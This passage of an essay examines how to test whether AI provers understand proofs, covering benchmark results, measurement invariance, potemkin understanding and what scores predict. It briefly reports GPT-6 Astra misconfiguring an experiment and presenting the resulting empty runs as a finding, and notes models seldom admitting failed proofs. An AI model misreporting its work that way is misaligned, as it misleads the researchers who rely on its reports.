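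The scores also depend on the whole system, not just the model inside it. ProofCouncil and MerLean both used GPT-6 Astra, but one did better than Astra alone and the other did worse. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra's.

In the third round, a wrong solution could lose marks, while a blank scored zero. Siege left five of the ten problems blank and was right on three of the other five. In the Open Proof Corpus, by contrast, models admitted they couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. Knowing when a proof has failed is part of checking it, so a test should give some credit to a system that leaves a problem blank when it can't solve it.

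Referees scored correctness, exposition and citations separately. They found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct. So these systems can produce a correct research proof without explaining it well, but that doesn't show that they don't understand it.

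*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turns the referees' reports from the second round into a test of proof checking, in which a model has to find the same errors the referees found. Since the proofs come from research, this is probably the most demanding of the checking tests.

### The parts that remain poorly tested

The table matches these benchmarks to the seven parts of proof comprehension.

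| Part | Closest test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | Li's renamed arithmetic | Giving examples of a definition |
| Logical status and framework | Structural errors in the proofs from Kong and colleagues | The role of a particular statement |
| Justification of claims | Checking in Kong and colleagues, hidden steps in Zhang and colleagues | Reasons for a correct step |
| Summary | None of these | The main idea |
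| Modular structure | Missing parts in Arkoudas and Batzoglou | How the parts of a mathematical proof depend on each other |
| Transfer | Problem 2 in Abouzaid and colleagues | Using an idea from a proof that the examiner has chosen |
| Illustration by example | None of these | Following the proof for a particular case |

Other benchmarks may fill some of the gaps. CogMath, for instance, tests whether models can explain a step, but only for word problems and competition questions. Four parts of comprehension concern the proof as a whole. The benchmarks above test two of them, structure and transfer, only in part, and none tests the other two, summary and illustration by example.

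These parts are harder to test because a program can't easily mark the answers. A proof has many acceptable summaries, unlike a hidden formula with one correct value. Demand for such tests is also lower. A company that wants a model to solve problems needs to know whether the model's proofs are correct, but may not care whether it can identify the lemma that mattered most.

### A test that could be run on an unpublished proof

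First Proof already produces most of the material for a better test. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, each contributor to the second round wrote out a full solution, which another expert refereed. Before the systems ran, the contributor also wrote a short statement of the proof's strategy and what was new about it. In a future round, the organisers could set aside a few of these proofs and give a model the proof itself instead of the problem. The contributor could then write five questions:

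1. **Summary.** What is the strategy, in at most 100 words? Specialists would compare pairs of summaries without knowing who wrote them, with the contributor's own statement among them.
2. **Structure.** What would fail without a certain lemma, and which later steps use it?
3. **Example.** How does the argument go in one particular case?
4. **Transfer.** Here are two altered versions of the theorem. Does the method still work for each, and if not, where does it break down? For sums of two squares, these could be the versions with x² + 2y² and with three squares.
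5. **Checking.** One copy of the proof contains a planted mistake. Where is it, and why is it wrong?

A strong model might answer some of these questions by finding its own proof, without learning anything from the one it was given. The organisers could control for this by giving a second copy of the model the theorem and the questions but not the proof. If that copy did just as well on a question about transfer, the question wouldn't be measuring comprehension of the proof.

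Researchers could also choose theorems that the model had failed to prove. GPT-6 Astra failed to solve three of the ten problems in First Proof's third round, and First Proof has since published the human solutions. The version that took part in early October can't have learned those solutions in training, so researchers could try the questions on it now, with its web access turned off. Three proofs would be too few for a reliable score. But if the model could explain where each argument would fail in a new case, and a copy that hadn't been shown the proofs could not, the model would have learned something from a proof it couldn't find itself.

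## Whether the same score means the same thing in a person and a machine

Suppose a graduate student and GPT-6 Astra both read an unpublished proof, answered the same questions about it and scored 80%. We could conclude that they understood the proof equally well only if the score is equally good evidence of understanding in both. A test that measures understanding in students may not measure it in language models.

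A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what its designers say it measures. For example, a proof-comprehension test has little construct validity if students can pass it by memorising. Measurement invariance is the property of a test whose scores mean the same thing in two different groups. Formally, for every score and every level of ability,

P(score | ability, group A) = P(score | ability, group B),

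where the bar means "given". Once you know how able someone is, knowing their group shouldn't change the score you expect from them. A word problem about cricket might fail this condition, because a child who knows the game could do better than an equally able child who doesn't. The groups can still have different average scores, as long as the difference comes from ability.

*Position* (2025), which calls for tests designed for AI, argues that human and AI scores can't be compared without measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. According to *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), researchers check for this thoroughly when they take a test from one human population to another. The check is surely needed even more when comparing people with machines.

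### An invented example

In an example with invented numbers, an examiner asks for a summary of the Gaussian proof about sums of two squares. A student who understands the proof has a 0.9 chance of writing a correct summary, and a student who doesn't has a 0.2 chance. A language model would also have a 0.9 chance if it understood the proof, but it has trained on so many summaries of proofs that it would have a 0.8 chance even if it didn't.

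Before reading the summary, the examiner thinks it equally likely that the writer does or doesn't understand. If a student's summary is correct, the probability of understanding rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82%.

For the model, it rises only to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%.

The two summaries could be identical, word for word, and the examiner should still learn much more from the student's.

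A correct summary is 4.5 times as likely from a student who understands the proof as from one who doesn't, but for the model the ratio is only 1.125. The model would have to summarise 13 proofs correctly to provide as much evidence of understanding as the student does with one. Even 13 would be enough only if its successes were independent, and they probably aren't, because training that supplied one good summary would tend to supply the others.

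Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real AI prover, and doing so seems to require already having a way to tell which provers understand.

### When a human test stops working

Some of the clearest failures of measurement invariance come from personality questionnaires. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), three language models took the BFI-2, a standard questionnaire about five broad traits. The models tended to agree with the statements, even when two of them meant opposite things. Their answers also didn't group into five traits as people's answers do.

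Yet the models' answers could have high internal consistency, a statistic that researchers also reported for the 2017 proof-comprehension tests. High consistency wouldn't prove that the tests work for AI provers. A prover's answers about a famous theorem might agree with one another because its training data included many accounts of that theorem.

Personality questionnaires ask people to describe themselves, so they have no correct answers, while most questions about a proof do. Their failure is therefore only a warning that tests of mathematical understanding might fail too. According to *Position*, a lack of invariance could mean that the test is flawed or that personality works differently in language models, if they have it at all. The same explanations would apply to a test of understanding, so if one failed an invariance check, that wouldn't show that AI provers don't understand mathematics.

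### Models that can define a concept but not use it

Exams can be short because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of testing on this observation. It defines an interpretation as any way of sorting examples into correct and incorrect uses of a concept, and a keystone as a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they have the right interpretation.

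If everyone either added decimals correctly or used Benny's rule, which gives .3 + .4 = .07, that one sum would be a keystone, because anyone who answered .7 would have to be adding correctly. But a machine might have a misunderstanding that no child has. If it added correctly except when one of the numbers contained a 6, it would answer .7 and pass. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages whose painted fronts supposedly impressed visitors.

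A person who doesn't understand has no chance of passing a keystone. If a model that doesn't understand can pass one, measurement invariance fails, meaning that the same score doesn't mean the same thing in a person and a model.

A human test can be valid for a language model whose misunderstandings are quite different from people's, as long as its questions catch all of them. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that human tests are valid for models only if the models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. Examiners do still need to know what mistakes a model makes, so that they can check whether the questions catch them.

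To look for potemkins, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 |
| Generation | Construct a game in which a particular player has a strictly dominant strategy | 0.40 |
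| Editing | Complete a haiku with a missing part | 0.40 |

For the classification figure, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers so that a score of 1 would mean guessing. The models were therefore wrong about 27% of the time on that task. The other two figures are ordinary proportions. Results also varied a good deal between models. On the generation task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23% of the time and Qwen2-VL 62%.

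GPT-4o once correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to produce a rhyme when using it, and then correctly answered that its words didn't rhyme. To find out how common such contradictions were, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge their own work in a separate conversation. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, but the rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini.

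However, o3-mini was much less consistent on another test, in which it wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and marked the answers. About a third of its marks differed from the expected ones. If consistent answers are to count as evidence of understanding in an AI prover, an examiner would need to try several kinds of question, because a prover could seem consistent on one kind and not on another.

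The experiment has a serious gap, because no group of people did the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people who can define a haiku fail to complete one. In mathematics, being able to state a definition is also doubtful evidence of understanding. As Avigad points out, a student can memorise the definition of a group without understanding groups.

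Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection. They repeated the analysis with a stricter keystone, which required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly, and found only a modest improvement. But they credited a model with understanding only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. Someone with a 95% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

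All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the failure rates probably don't describe current AI provers. The experiment still shows that a model can define a concept correctly and then fail to use it, so a correct definition alone is weak evidence of understanding.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) studied the limits of mathematical reasoning in language models using variations on grade-school problems. It is now mainly of historical interest, because later models have solved far harder problems. But a model that can solve hard problems may still be unreliable when the details change. For example, changing the inputs to a computer program exposed a weakness in GPT-5.2 but not in Gemini 3 Pro.

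### What takes people longer takes models longer

People and models are alike in some respects. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that in 2025, Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same set of problems, which covered seven types. They timed the people to the millisecond but counted the tokens each model wrote while reasoning, because a model's speed depends heavily on its hardware.

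The preprint *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* reports that problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. This held for individual problems within a task as well as between tasks. Arithmetic was the easiest type for both people and models. The most demanding was the ARC challenge, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to work out how one coloured grid turns into another and apply the same change to a new grid.

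If a test measures the same ability in people and models, the questions that are hard for one group should generally be hard for the other. Finding such a match is some support for using human tests on models, but the match could also come from the problems themselves. Multiplying six-digit numbers takes more steps than multiplying two-digit ones, whether a child or a simple computer program does it, so finding the same problems harder doesn't show that the program thinks like a child.

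Fedorenko and de Varda consider the match one way the models think like people, but they don't yet know whether the models represent information as the brain does. De Varda says that a model's written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when its answer is right, and he suspects that the real computation doesn't happen in language. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added two numbers likewise didn't match the method it used.

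The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* covers research that found a different pattern. The benchmark had only 40 initial tasks, and the researchers didn't try it on proprietary models. The match with human effort may therefore depend on the problems and the models.

Models can also stop resembling people from one generation to the next. According to *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, earlier models made errors typical of quick human judgement, but ChatGPT did not. Even if researchers showed that a test worked the same way for people and one model, they couldn't assume it would for the next.

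Token counts might still be useful for testing proof comprehension. Mathematicians look back more often at steps that need a reason than at other steps, and an examiner could see whether an AI prover also writes more about those steps when it checks a proof. If it spent as many tokens on a routine definition as on the step where i enters the Gaussian proof, it might not have recognised which was important. This evidence would be inconclusive, since the prover might already know the step too well to need to dwell on it.

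### Hidden ability and borrowed fluency

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A student who knows the material but panics in the exam performs below their competence. Chen and colleagues note that performance can hide competence that would appear under other conditions, but it can also exceed genuine ability.

Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that tests designed around people can hide a machine's abilities, and Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have made a similar case. The underlying mistake is anthropocentric bias, the assumption that the human way of doing something is the standard. An examiner with this bias might present a problem in a form that is easy for people but awkward for a model, or dismiss a working method, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding, because people don't use it.

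Another invented example shows how little a failure can mean. Suppose an examiner prints a question so that the text runs down the page in columns. As before, a student has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly with understanding and 0.2 without. The model has trouble with the layout, so its chances are 0.4 with understanding and 0.2 without. If the student gets the question wrong, the probability that they understand falls from 50% to 11%. If the model gets it wrong, the probability falls only to

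(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 43%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had this kind of trouble with competition problems set out in columns. Refusals, like those of Claude Opus 4.6 in the same experiment, cause a similar problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* reports a refusal rate of nearly 30% for standard human questionnaires across the major models. If an examiner counts refusals as wrong answers, the test may be measuring a safety policy.

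The opposite mistake is to give a model credit for repeating fluent wording from its training text. Students can also repeat wording they have read, but a large language model has been trained on more summaries of proofs than any student has read.

Making a test harder to pass from memory can also make it more likely to miss understanding. Scrambling the names in the Natural Number Game, for example, made memory less useful but may also have made the rules slower to read. If a question is strange enough that no model could have memorised it, a model that understands the mathematics may still fail because of how the question is posed.

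When a question in ordinary prose is about a well-known proof, the greater danger is probably that a model will repeat explanations from its training text without understanding them. Current models have little trouble reading such questions, and their training text contains many answers. With unpublished proofs, a model has less to repeat, and an examiner should take more care that the notation and format don't prevent it from showing what it understands.

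### What a score predicts

We can learn what a score means by checking what it predicts. Universities use exam results partly because students who do well usually cope with the next course. If a model's score doesn't predict what the same score would predict in a person, the two scores probably don't mean the same thing.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 language models human tests of sexism, racism and morality, then compared the scores with how the models behaved in realistic tasks. The scores didn't match the behaviour, and some of the correlations were negative.

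According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch has also tested leading models on work its own employees do. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October round in which six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

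Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. They would have regarded 100% as good enough to hand the task over to AI. They warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is two thirds of the way to that standard, because the models may have met the easier requirements.

The 98% and 65% measure different things, so the gap between them isn't evidence that GPT-6 Astra lacks mathematical understanding. Plenty of excellent mathematicians can't design a clear graphic. A mistake Astra made in a pilot experiment on other AI models is more revealing. Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

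We would expect a person who could solve nearly every problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier to ask why so many runs had come back empty. But nobody gave the experiment to a group of mathematicians, and even a brilliant mathematician who had never worked with language models might make the same mistake. The comparison suggests, but does not establish, that a high score predicts less about a model's judgement than about a person's.

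Epoch tested six newer models in November, and none met its standard for employees, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two strongest, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about the same on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and have trouble identifying the main findings.

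Two models with the same overall score can differ a good deal in what they can do, and breaking the score down by subject can reveal some of the difference. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks can mislead partly because their designers favour tasks that are easy to mark, and because developers sometimes train a model for a particular benchmark, much as a school might teach its students to pass the SAT.

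The gap between benchmarks and paid work is also closing. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Epoch dropped one charting task from its own trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt.

Within mathematics, FrontierMath has been a better guide. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra had already helped solve long-standing open problems, and the model later did well in First Proof's third round, although the referees faulted many of its citations. Its FrontierMath score was a better indication of its ability to solve research problems than of its ability to relate the solutions to existing literature.

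None of these studies shows what a proof-comprehension score would predict in an AI prover. The most relevant outcome would be whether a prover that scored well could later use the proof's main idea to prove something new. Researchers could also measure this in students and see whether students and provers with the same score succeed equally often.

### What a fair comparison would require

A fair comparison must start with a precise claim. Chen and colleagues recommend specifying which system is under discussion, what it is supposed to understand and what would count as understanding, then checking whether the evidence fits. For example, a test could support the claim that GPT-6 Astra, working without web access, can tell which changes to a particular theorem would make its proof fail, but no test could settle the broader claim that GPT-6 Astra understands mathematics.

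People would also have to take the test, which they didn't do for CogMath or the potemkin experiments. In the best comparison, students, mathematicians and AI provers would answer questions about the same unpublished proofs, and the markers wouldn't know who had written each answer.

People and machines should answer the same questions, but the conditions can differ. A student may need a printed page and a free afternoon, while a prover needs clean text and enough tokens to finish. If the conditions don't suit the test-taker, the examiner could mistake a problem with the setup for a property of the model, as GPT-6 Astra did.

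The hardest part would be estimating how often a system without understanding gets a question right. Researchers can interview students who answered correctly to find out who relied on memory. For models, they could train a small one on summaries of certain proofs, without the proofs themselves or the mathematics behind them. If it still summarised those proofs correctly 80% of the time, a correct summary would be poor evidence of understanding. A large prover might behave differently, but for an unpublished proof, researchers could use as a control a second copy of the prover that hadn't seen the proof.

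Researchers could also check for measurement invariance statistically. *Position* describes estimating separately for people and for language models how answers depend on ability, then testing whether the results differ. If a question were much easier for models than for people who did equally well on the rest of the test, researchers would have reason to suspect that the models had another way of answering it.

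But this kind of analysis needs many independent test-takers. Running the same prover hundreds of times would be more like testing one student repeatedly. Different provers aren't fully independent either, because they learn from much of the same text.

Until there is enough data, examiners will have to rely on questions that are hard to answer without understanding. For the Gaussian proof, they could use the questions about x² + 2y² and sums of three squares, if they required a correct reason for each answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that students and models both had a 0.6 chance of getting everything right if they understood the proof and a 0.1 chance if they didn't. A fully correct response would then raise the probability of understanding from 50% to 86% for both. For the model, this is much stronger evidence than the summary, which raised the probability only to 53%.

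Even a good question may become a worse test of understanding over time. If a company trained its next prover on thousands of questions about altered theorems, the chance that the prover would answer such a question correctly without understanding it could rise from 0.1 towards 0.8. Researchers would then need to estimate that chance again or write a different kind of question.
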